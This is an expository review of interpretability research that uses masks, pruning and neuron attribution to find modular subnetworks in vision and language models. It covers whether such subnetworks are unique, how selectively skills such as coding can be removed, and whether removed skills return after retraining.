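Masks can also be trained to find the separation directly. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the neurons and attention heads behind a single fact in a single format, such as a country's official language in a multiple-choice question. In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing them lowered accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. This shows that each format depends on some parts of its own. It can't show how much the formats share, because the training objective rewarded masks for this selective effect and penalized them for including anything the other formats needed.

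*Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan et al., 2023) used a similar objective to learn a mask over individual weights in GPT-2. Removing the selected weights, 1.4% of those the mask covered, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 591 on the chosen facts and left it almost unchanged on other facts. Removing the same number of random weights raised it by 24 on the chosen facts and 15 on the others.

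## Masks for the separate steps of one task, tested against random networks

Csordás and colleagues trained masks for tasks that a network had learned separately, such as addition and multiplication. A network may also be trained on one task that takes several steps, but never on any step alone. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether such a network has a separate subnetwork for each step, a property they call structural compositionality. The network might instead learn only the combination, perhaps by comparing new inputs with stored templates.

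We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system has separate parts for colour and shape. A system that does might still call a blue circle red if it had learned that blue is rare.

### Two steps behind one rule

In the main vision task, the network receives four images and has to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape is inside another and touches it. The fourth breaks this "Inside-Contact" rule. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, compares the lists in pairs and picks the image least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two more rules, Inside-Number and Number-Contact, involve the number of shapes.

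To look for the "inside" step, Lepori and colleagues froze a trained network and trained a mask on a simpler task, in which three images had one shape inside another, whether or not the shapes touched, and the fourth did not. They then tested the masked network on two sets of examples. In both, three images followed the full rule and the fourth broke it. In the target test, the shapes in the odd image touched but neither was inside the other, so the network had to detect "inside". In the other test, one shape was inside the other without touching it, so the network had to detect "contact". Finally, they inverted the mask to remove the subnetwork and repeated both tests.

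If the network is modular, the subnetwork for "inside" should do better on the target test than on the other test, and the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the two steps are entangled, the subnetwork and the rest of the network should each be about equally accurate on both tests.

The language tasks used sentences in the same way. For one rule, three sentences had a singular subject and verb, and the fourth had a plural subject or a plural verb. Another rule concerned pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Both rules also had plural versions.

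Lepori and colleagues trained three networks of each type for each rule, and three masks for each step in each network. They avoided dropout because it makes networks more robust to losing a subnetwork. Most networks learned their rules almost perfectly, but one ResNet50, a convolutional network, reached only 76% on Inside-Contact. They excluded the vision transformer because it did not reach the required 90% with any of 16 combinations of settings. Its best results were 86% on Number-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number and 46% on Inside-Contact. This leaves ResNet50, the broader Wide ResNet50 and BERT-Small, a language model with four layers.

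### A mask that hardens gradually

Csordás and colleagues drew a new random mask at each training step. Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification, which involves no sampling. It multiplies each weight by

$$m_i=\sigma(\beta s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is an adjustable number and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turns logits into probabilities. Training adjusts $s_i$, while $\beta$ rises on a fixed schedule to 200. With $\beta=1$, values of 0.05 and −0.05 for $s_i$ give multipliers of 0.51 and 0.49. With $\beta=200$, they give 0.99995 and 0.00005. A small penalty on the multipliers favours removing weights. At the end, weights with a positive $s_i$ stay at full strength and the others become zero.

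The in-between values give training a true gradient, so it doesn't need the straight-through estimator. They also let the mask rescale weights temporarily, which Csordás and colleagues wanted to avoid, but the final mask can't rescale them. Lepori and colleagues chose the method because it had produced sparser and more accurate subnetworks than sampled masks in earlier work.

### What the subnetworks did

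When the subnetworks were kept alone, they did better on their own step in all 16 combinations of network type, rule and step, always by a statistically significant margin. Removing them gave a weaker result, and the difference between the two tests was significant for three of six steps in ResNet50, two of six in Wide ResNet50 and three of four in BERT-Small.

The Number-Contact results were especially uneven. In ResNet50, removing the contact subnetwork was selective, but removing the number subnetwork was not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network has a small module for contact and handles number more diffusely, but this fits poorly with the subnetwork sizes they report. In two of the three networks, the contact masks kept 31% to 42% of the weights they covered, while the number masks kept less than 3%. In the third network, the contact mask was the smaller one. The uneven result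 could therefore come from differences between the masks as well as from the way the network computes. Pruning the networks before the search made little difference, so the result was not due to unneeded weights.

Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the effects of removing subnetworks more consistently selective. The evidence is weaker for singular pronouns, because two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn that rule. In vision, pretraining ResNet50 had no clear benefit. But Lepori and colleagues pretrained it only on images from the same three tasks, so the amount and variety of the data may matter more than the difference between language and vision.

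### Masks that make untrained networks work

A ResNet50 of this kind has about 27.9 million weights that a mask could cover, so the number of possible masks has more than eight million digits. With so many masks to choose from, there is a serious risk of finding one that produces an ability the network never used.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed how powerful such a search can be. They studied sparse subnetworks that learn well after their weights are reset to their original random values. These subnetworks learned better with the pruned weights fixed at zero than at their starting values, apparently because most of those weights had been moving towards zero anyway, so setting them to zero did part of what training would have done.

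Zhou and colleagues applied masks to networks whose weights had never been trained. They called a mask that produced better-than-chance accuracy a supermask. A simple supermask kept only the weights that had become large, without changing sign, when a copy of the network was trained. Applied to the untrained weights, it gave 79% accuracy on MNIST and up to 24% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Training the masks directly, and scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, raised accuracy to 97.8% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights in the ordinary way gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

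Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They suspected that sampling had limited the accuracy of the earlier masks, since training would probably never sample the same subnetwork twice. Their method gives every weight a score, keeps a fixed share of the weights in each layer, choosing those with the highest scores, and adjusts only the scores. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, it found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, did equally well. The weights in the untrained network had random signs but equal sizes within each layer. When their sizes were random too, accuracy was 68%.

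A counting argument makes this less mysterious. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a random network happens to work well, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them works is roughly

$$(1-q)^S,$$

which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Even 100 weights allow about $10^{29}$ ways to keep exactly half. The formula treats subnetworks as independent although they share weights, so it is an intuition and not a proof. Other researchers have since proved that a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller one. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends such proofs to the attention layers of transformers.

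In practice, masking can also make random language models perform well. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, masked a random one-layer transformer and reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation datasets, though they gave it pretrained word representations.

A better method of searching for modules is therefore more likely to find a subnetwork that the network really uses, but also more likely to assemble one that it doesn't use.

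### The random-network control

Lepori and colleagues addressed this threat by training the same kinds of masks on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks. When tested on their own, these subnetworks also did better on their target step than on the other. None of the six differences between trained and random networks was significant at the 5% level for ResNet50, while three of the four were for BERT-Small. However, the effects for ResNet50 and BERT-Small had opposite signs, so for one of them, masks must have separated the steps more sharply in random networks than in trained ones. The labels in the paper's table suggest that this was BERT-Small.

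The mask's training goal almost guarantees a pass on this half of the test. A mask for "inside" is trained to make images look alike whenever one shape is inside another, whether or not the shapes touch. In the other test, all four images have one shape inside another, so a successful mask should make them hard to tell apart, even if it built the ability to detect "inside" from random weights.

Removal is less likely to give a false positive because mask training never selects the weights outside the mask for their ability to perform the other step. Those weights can perform it only if the original network already could without relying on the removed weights, and an untrained network could not. When Lepori and colleagues removed the subnetworks from random ResNet50s, accuracy fell to chance on both tests. Random BERT-Small networks often did better on the target test after removal, whereas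 a modular network should do worse.

The table shows where the effect of removing a subnetwork differed significantly from no selectivity, and from the effect in random networks.

| Network and rule | Step removed | Different from no selectivity | Different from random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Inside | No | No |
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
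| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Number | No | No |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Verb | No | Yes |
| BERT-Small, pronouns | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, pronouns | Noun it refers to | Yes | Yes |

Six of the ten steps pass both comparisons. Both steps pass for Inside-Number and for the pronoun rule, which is the pattern of a double dissociation. This is good evidence that training can produce separate parts for steps that a network was never trained on alone. Both steps fail for Inside-Contact, the example that Lepori and colleagues use to explain their idea.

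The comparison with random networks is less strict than it appears. For each step in each trained network, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one that gave the most selective removal. They reused those settings on the random networks, which put the random networks at a disadvantage. Random ResNet50s also scored at chance on both tests after removal, so a trained ResNet50 needs little more than some selectivity to beat them. For the verb step in BERT-Small, the trained network's result differs from the random networks' results only because the random networks showed the reverse pattern.

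### Whether there is only one subnetwork

A mask can reflect something the network learned and still be one of many that would work. Lepori and colleagues compared masks from repeated searches in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number. The three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.96 in every layer. The three for "number" overlapped by 0.13 to 0.52, far more than the roughly 0.01 expected for random masks of the same size, but low enough to suggest that several different sets of weights can perform that step.

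Even close agreement can't prove that a subnetwork is unique, because the same method may keep finding the same solution. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for alternatives by penalizing masks for reusing parts of earlier ones. Their masks covered the connections between attention heads and other large components of GPT-2, not individual weights. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the right name.

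Two subnetworks each chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500, and they shared only 96. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Removing either subnetwork from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. By the usual standards, either could have been mistaken for the module responsible for the task.

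Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no privileged mechanism, but some of their results suggest a small common core. The subnetworks from 20 searches with the penalty shared only 11 connections, yet those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three connections alone were 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Removing all three from the earlier subnetworks reduced their average accuracy to 52%, and new searches that excluded them found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy. Such searches succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names and searched for each half separately. The larger subnetworks are clearly not unique, but the evidence against a shared core is much weaker.

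Subnetworks can also differ less from one another when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. With another search method, the lowest overlap between subnetworks was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Results for single neurons are similarly mixed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three small language models. In one test, a model had to say who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Setting the chosen neurons to the values they had when the model was asked to name the main character could change its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where a whole group changed the answer, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.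 This was more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer.

Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can pass a random control without containing the information it seems to contain. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of information about any particular capital. A mask that sets weights to zero could mislead researchers in the same way.

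A subnetwork's stability seems to depend on the task and the method. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between subnetworks found with different random starts and different examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) states that replacing examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the subnetwork found. In the tiny logic networks of Méloux and colleagues, the median number of valid explanations, counting both subnetworks and interpretations of their neurons, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

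Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique to be useful for predicting or controlling a network. Someone who wants to build with subnetworks may need only one that works. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) used continuous sparsification to find subnetworks for ten string-editing operations, then combined some of them to handle other tasks. *CircuitTree* (2026) combined many subnetworks into a system for transcribing syllables. The combined system was 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.0% when the subnetworks ran separately. Uniqueness matters more to someone trying to delete a dangerous ability, because another subnetwork might still provide it.

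## Removing one skill from a language model by selective pruning

Deleting an ability from a language model only requires finding neurons whose removal destroys that ability and spares the others, not a subnetwork that can perform the ability alone. Nicholas Pochinkov began looking for such neurons in 2023, in one of the first attempts to separate language models' skills by pruning. He chose to remove coding because good datasets exist for it and the experiments carry little risk. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) develops this work into a method called selective pruning and proposes using it to remove harmful skills such as manipulation.

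### Scoring neurons by a ratio

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each word's position separately. This part has a wide row of neurons in the middle, and these were the main targets. The method gives each neuron $n$ the score

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}.$$

$D_{\text{forget}}$ contains examples of the unwanted skill, and $D_{\text{retain}}$ contains examples of what the model should keep. $I$ is the neuron's importance on a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method prunes the neurons with the highest scores first.

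"Importance" here means how active a neuron is, not how much damage removing it would do. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four measures: how often the neuron's activation is positive, its average absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. They reasoned that most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, so an activation far from zero probably carries information. The measures can disagree. For example, a neuron whose activation is always 2 has an average absolute value of 2 but a standard deviation of 0, and its constant signal can't distinguish one input from another. The average absolute value worked most reliably, and the main results use it.

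These invented figures show why the ratio matters.

| Neuron | Average activity on code | Average activity on other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Neuron A is more active on code than neuron B, but it is even more active on other text, so removing it would probably damage the whole model. The ratio instead selects B, which is much less active than A but active mainly on code. The ratio still measures only activity, so B might be active on code and have almost no effect on the output.

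Pochinkov and Schoots measured the model's activity over 100,000 predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word), then removed the top 2% of feed-forward neurons. They measured again after each removal in case backup parts of the model had taken over. No feed-forward neurons remain after 50 rounds, so the informative results come from the earlier rounds.

### Coding against other text

The tests covered three families of models that predict the next token (OPT, Galactica and Pythia), in sizes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also included RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. The code came from GitHub, where programmers share their work. The other text came from the Pile, a large general collection, excluding the parts labelled as GitHub.

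Selective pruning harmed the largest OPT model's performance on code much more than on other text, but it harmed both. When accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and when the first had fallen by 20%, the second had fallen by about 80%. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code while it doubled on other text.

Code might just be the more fragile skill, so Pochinkov and Schoots also ran the reverse experiment, removing the neurons that favoured general text and trying to keep code. This harmed general text more than code. A difference in fragility can't explain both results, so together they are a partial double dissociation.

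Random removal, the other control, also opened a gap between the two skills, and its size depended on which skill was the target. In the reverse experiment, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random, so choosing neurons by a ratio of activities doesn't guarantee selectivity. Pochinkov had also found in 2023 that trying to remove Python from the smallest models while keeping other programming languages worked hardly better than random pruning. Python and other code were somewhat easier to separate in larger models, but still harder to separate than code and general text. One would expect this if models use much of the same machinery for different programming languages.

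Narrow visual categories were easier to remove. In a vision transformer trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, selective pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A network retrained from scratch without rocket images scored 90.1% on the other classes.

It is less clear what the language models lost. The most common tokens in Python code include spaces, line breaks and brackets, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy on code by failing to predict them. Pochinkov and Schoots also measured accuracy ignoring the 50 most common tokens and counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten best guesses. The removal then looked slightly more selective, so punctuation can't be the whole explanation. They leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to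 handle text in the format of code.

### Attention neurons

In 2023 Pochinkov judged that attention was general and feed-forward layers were task-specific, but the 2024 paper concludes that both contain specialized neurons. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on other text.

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
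|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

The earlier judgement was roughly right for OPT, but in Pythia the two kinds of neuron were equally easy to separate. The size of the pruned unit also matters. On a more lenient measure of accuracy, removing individual attention neurons produced gaps of 35 to 38 points, compared with 15 to 19 for whole heads. A head can evidently contain both neurons that favour code and neurons that don't.

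Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout made the feed-forward neurons more specialized, since Pythia was the only one of these language models trained without it. They had expected the opposite, because dropout encourages redundancy. But redundancy might help selective pruning. If dropout creates near-copies of neurons, as Lange and colleagues found in small image networks, the copies will have similar scores and be removed together. The model families also differ in their training data and other details, so comparing four models can't show that dropout is the cause.

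Attention neurons were specialized enough that removing 6.5% of them from GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 18.0 to 18.5.

### Groups of neurons that work on the same inputs

Selective pruning ranks neurons for a skill that the researcher has named, whereas *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) grouped feed-forward neurons without reference to any skill. It relied on the observation that few of these neurons are active at once. In T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons. An inactive neuron in this model outputs exactly zero, so skipping it saves computation without changing the model's output.

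To take advantage of this, they divided each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons, which they call experts. The name comes from "mixture of experts" models, which are built with such groups from the start. One version groups neurons with similar incoming weights, and another groups neurons that are often active together. A small added network, the router, predicts which groups will be most active on each input, and the model computes only those. The converted models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters for each input.

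Random groups of neurons worked almost as well as groups based on shared activity, so this result is not strong evidence for modules. With a fifth of the neurons in use, T5-Large scored 79.0% on a reading comprehension test with the activity-based groups and 75.0% with random ones, compared with 81.3% for the original model. Most of the success therefore came from sparse activity and a good router. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) gives more direct evidence of function. It reports that neurons specialized for one function cluster in certain experts, and that perturbing the activity of those experts significantly affects that function.

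In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared such groups with the neurons that selective pruning picks out, using a vision transformer and Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. For each kind of text, they removed high-scoring feed-forward neurons from Mistral until its accuracy on that text fell by 20%, then measured how much its performance on the other kinds suffered.

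Removing the neurons for one subject often lowered performance on related subjects too. Pruning for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, lowered scores on exam questions about anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge. In the vision transformer, pruning for insects also lowered accuracy on other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, reptiles and aquatic mammals tended to fall together. Pruning for one of two related subjects didn't always affect the other as much as the reverse. When the researchers aimed for an 80% drop in performance on a class instead of 50%, the pruning became much less selective, perhaps because the untouched attention layers still carried a strong signal about the class.

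In Mistral, the effects of pruning did not always match the subject pruned. Removing the neurons for legal texts had only a modest effect on questions about professional law. Pruning for philosophy papers harmed predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than pruning for the proceedings themselves did. After pruning for code, the score on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original value.

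The selected sets averaged 12.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the vision transformer and 3.4% in Mistral, so two unrelated sets in Mistral would share about 3.4% of their members. Sets for related texts, such as medical abstracts and full medical papers, overlapped far more than most pairs. Part of this overlap may come from the scoring rule. Every score for a given model has the neuron's activity on the same general dataset in its denominator, so a neuron that has low activity on general text can score highly for several specialized subjects.

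A bigger doubt is that much of the pattern of overlaps also appeared when Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the analysis on control versions of both models with random weights. Training weakened most of the extreme overlaps, especially between dissimilar subjects, and strengthened some between similar subjects, such as two categories of vehicle. The researchers see the resemblance between the random and trained models as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network's starting weights contain subnetworks that can learn well.

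The data and the architecture are a simpler and more likely explanation for the similarity between trained and random networks than the lottery ticket hypothesis. Medical abstracts and medical papers share many words, so they will activate many of the same neurons even when the weights are random. The lottery ticket hypothesis also concerns the particular weights from which training began, whereas these control networks seem to have had fresh random weights. The differences between the trained and random networks show what training has organized.

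The neurons selected for a subject were also concentrated in fewer MoEfication groups in the trained models than in the random ones. The match between selected neurons and groups was closest in the early layers of the vision transformer, while in Mistral it was closer in the early and late layers than in the middle. Mistral's early and late layers are nearest to the words themselves, so their groups may reflect vocabulary more than knowledge of a subject. Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neurons with similar incoming weights tend to be active on the same inputs, and the pruning score measures activity.

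### Whether the skill is gone

A behaviour can disappear because the whole model has stopped working. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, its share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed. After a second step of the same size, the exam score dropped to zero and perplexity exceeded 100,000. The model still produced no comments above the toxicity threshold, so counting only those would not have distinguished the broken model from the working one. Its average toxicity rose because its output was garbled. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports a similar problem. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the model could still recite 330 memorized passages after random attention heads were removed, compared with 473 after targeted removal,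 but only because random removal had badly damaged its ability to produce language.

Even if the rest of the model still works after pruning, the skill may be hidden or slightly broken rather than removed. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than methods that only hide it. They did not test this by retraining the model, which they considered too expensive.

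A retraining test has to distinguish recovering an old ability from learning it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test for facts. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Since the test facts couldn't be inferred from the retraining facts, any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, the models regained at least 88% of their accuracy. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods that adjust weights by further training, not pruning. They also note that their test is hard to adapt to coding, because training on some examples of code inevitably teaches a model about others.

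Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested pruning on small language models trained to pick out names in text. In DistilBERT, they removed the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The neurons that took over had often responded to related things before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus". But the retraining used the original task's data, so the model may have learned the task again with help from related features.

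In DistilGPT2, a second model in the same study, the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names were less necessary for the task than randomly chosen ones, which casts doubt on choosing neurons by their activity. Removing them lowered the model's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran a cleaner test by training small networks to compute whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. The networks learned a nine-bit version of this task only after learning three simpler versions, each using three of those bits. The researchers pruned networks to keep one nine-bit skill and remove another, then retrained them briefly on nine-bit problems alone. This was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so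 any recovery meant that part of it had survived pruning. The unwanted skill often partly recovered, but in some networks pruning removed it permanently. When the researchers first trained a network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code, removing the neurons with the smallest estimated effect on that task. After moderate retraining on Python, this model did no better than one that had lost random neurons. They conclude that the relevant features don't seem to sit in a distinct set of Python neurons, at least not one they can identify with their score. Some of the selective damage that researchers measure immediately after pruning may therefore be disruption that retraining can soon repair.

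*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) found much sharper separation in Qwen2.5 models specialized for mathematics or code. Removing the 10% of feed-forward neurons most selective for a model's speciality reduced its accuracy on that speciality to nearly zero, while its answers to general questions and everyday dialogue stayed relatively similar to the original model's. Removing the least selective 10% lowered the larger mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2% but changed the other answers more. Similarity to the original answers is a lenient test, since an answer can resemble the original and still be wrong. Siam and colleagues reported recovery only for models that had lost their least selective neurons, so it is unclear how quickly a model would regain mathematics after losing the neurons most selective for it.

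## Which neurons serve which tasks in large language models

Removing one skill at a time reveals little about how a model's abilities are arranged as a whole. Three recent studies compared many tasks or skills inside the same models and came to different conclusions. One reports that language and three kinds of reasoning use largely separate neurons, while another concludes that cognitive skills are spread across the model. The third found separate groups of neurons without naming any tasks, but its method always returns the number of groups the researchers choose.

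### Scoring every neuron at once

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks concern language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty concern formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), nine concern physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain, and the team wanted to know whether language models divide in the same way. Many of the tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so their assignment to a network is an informed guess.

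Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. After "The keys on the table" the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". Activation patching directly tests whether a neuron affects this choice. It runs the model on one prompt, gives the neuron the value it had on the other, and measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes. But it needs a separate run for every neuron, and each of these models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons.

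Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

$$\text{score}_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative prompt, and $M$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to its activity. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that scoring every neuron on a pair of prompts takes only two ordinary runs and one computation of slopes.

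If $z_i'$ were zero, this would be activity times slope, which is, apart from the sign, the pruning score that Patil and colleagues used on their Boolean networks. Kramár and colleagues trace the approximation partly to *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), which explains the resemblance. The ratios used in selective pruning measure only activity, not slope.

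Measuring a neuron's activity against its value on a second prompt, instead of against zero, can change which neurons rank as most important. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 5 on both prompts, neuron B has 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and both have a slope of 1. The pruning score is 5 for A and 2 for B, but the attribution patching score is 0 for A and 1.5 for B. The model might need A to process either sentence, but A doesn't help it choose between "are" and "is".

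The estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that the effect of a large change is proportional to that of a small one. Attribution patching keeps the slopes and drops the curvature, the reverse of what Optimal Brain Damage did. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, mostly because of how later layers responded. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects for the connections between components ($R^2=0.27$).

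The problem is probably milder for Han and colleagues, who scored each neuron after its activation function. Zhang and Wang found that adding the curvature there improved the estimates by only 2% to 7%, which they attributed to the model being almost linear at that point. Some important neurons could still be missing from the rankings, because Kramár and colleagues showed that a neuron can score near zero when its direct effect on the output almost cancels its effect through later layers.

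### Four domains in the top 0.1%

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their selected neurons (an intersection over union of 12.9%), and two tasks in different domains shared about 6% (3.0%). Sorting the tasks into four groups by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78.

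They then tested the neurons by ablation, taking the top neurons for one task, running the model on a second task, and replacing those neurons' values with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
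|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The result for social reasoning is the weakest. Removing the social neurons damaged social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.074$). Social tasks were also not significantly more sensitive to the removal of social neurons than to the removal of other domains' neurons ($p=0.146$).

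The averages also depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Some of the formal tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so one would expect them to share neurons.

Much of the damage came from the ablation method. Replacing a neuron's values with those from the alternative prompt does more than disable it, because the new values push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, ablating formal-reasoning neurons this way lowered scores on formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by 6.2. For language the loss fell from 19.6 points to 8.5, for physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7, and for social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.5. Zeroing was still selective,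 since scores on tasks in other domains fell by less than one point on average. But the model kept most of each ability without these neurons. Siam and colleagues had to remove 10% of the feed-forward neurons, a hundred times as many, to reduce a model's ability in its speciality to almost nothing.

As a control, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which handled the language tasks but failed at reasoning. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. The team concludes that the separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks, which is plausible, but GPT-2 is a poor control. It usually preferred the same answer to both prompts, so there was little variation in its choices to trace to particular neurons, and 0.1%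 of its feed-forward neurons is only about 37. A large model with random weights would be a better test of whether the prompts and the architecture produce some of the pattern, as they did when Pochinkov and colleagues examined Mistral.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. This similarity explains part of the overlap between their neurons, but not all of it. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts matched the domains less well than grouping them by neurons. The best text measure, from a model that represents the meaning of sentences, had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. When the researchers controlled for this measure, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater overlap, but the coefficient was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they used cruder measures of wording.

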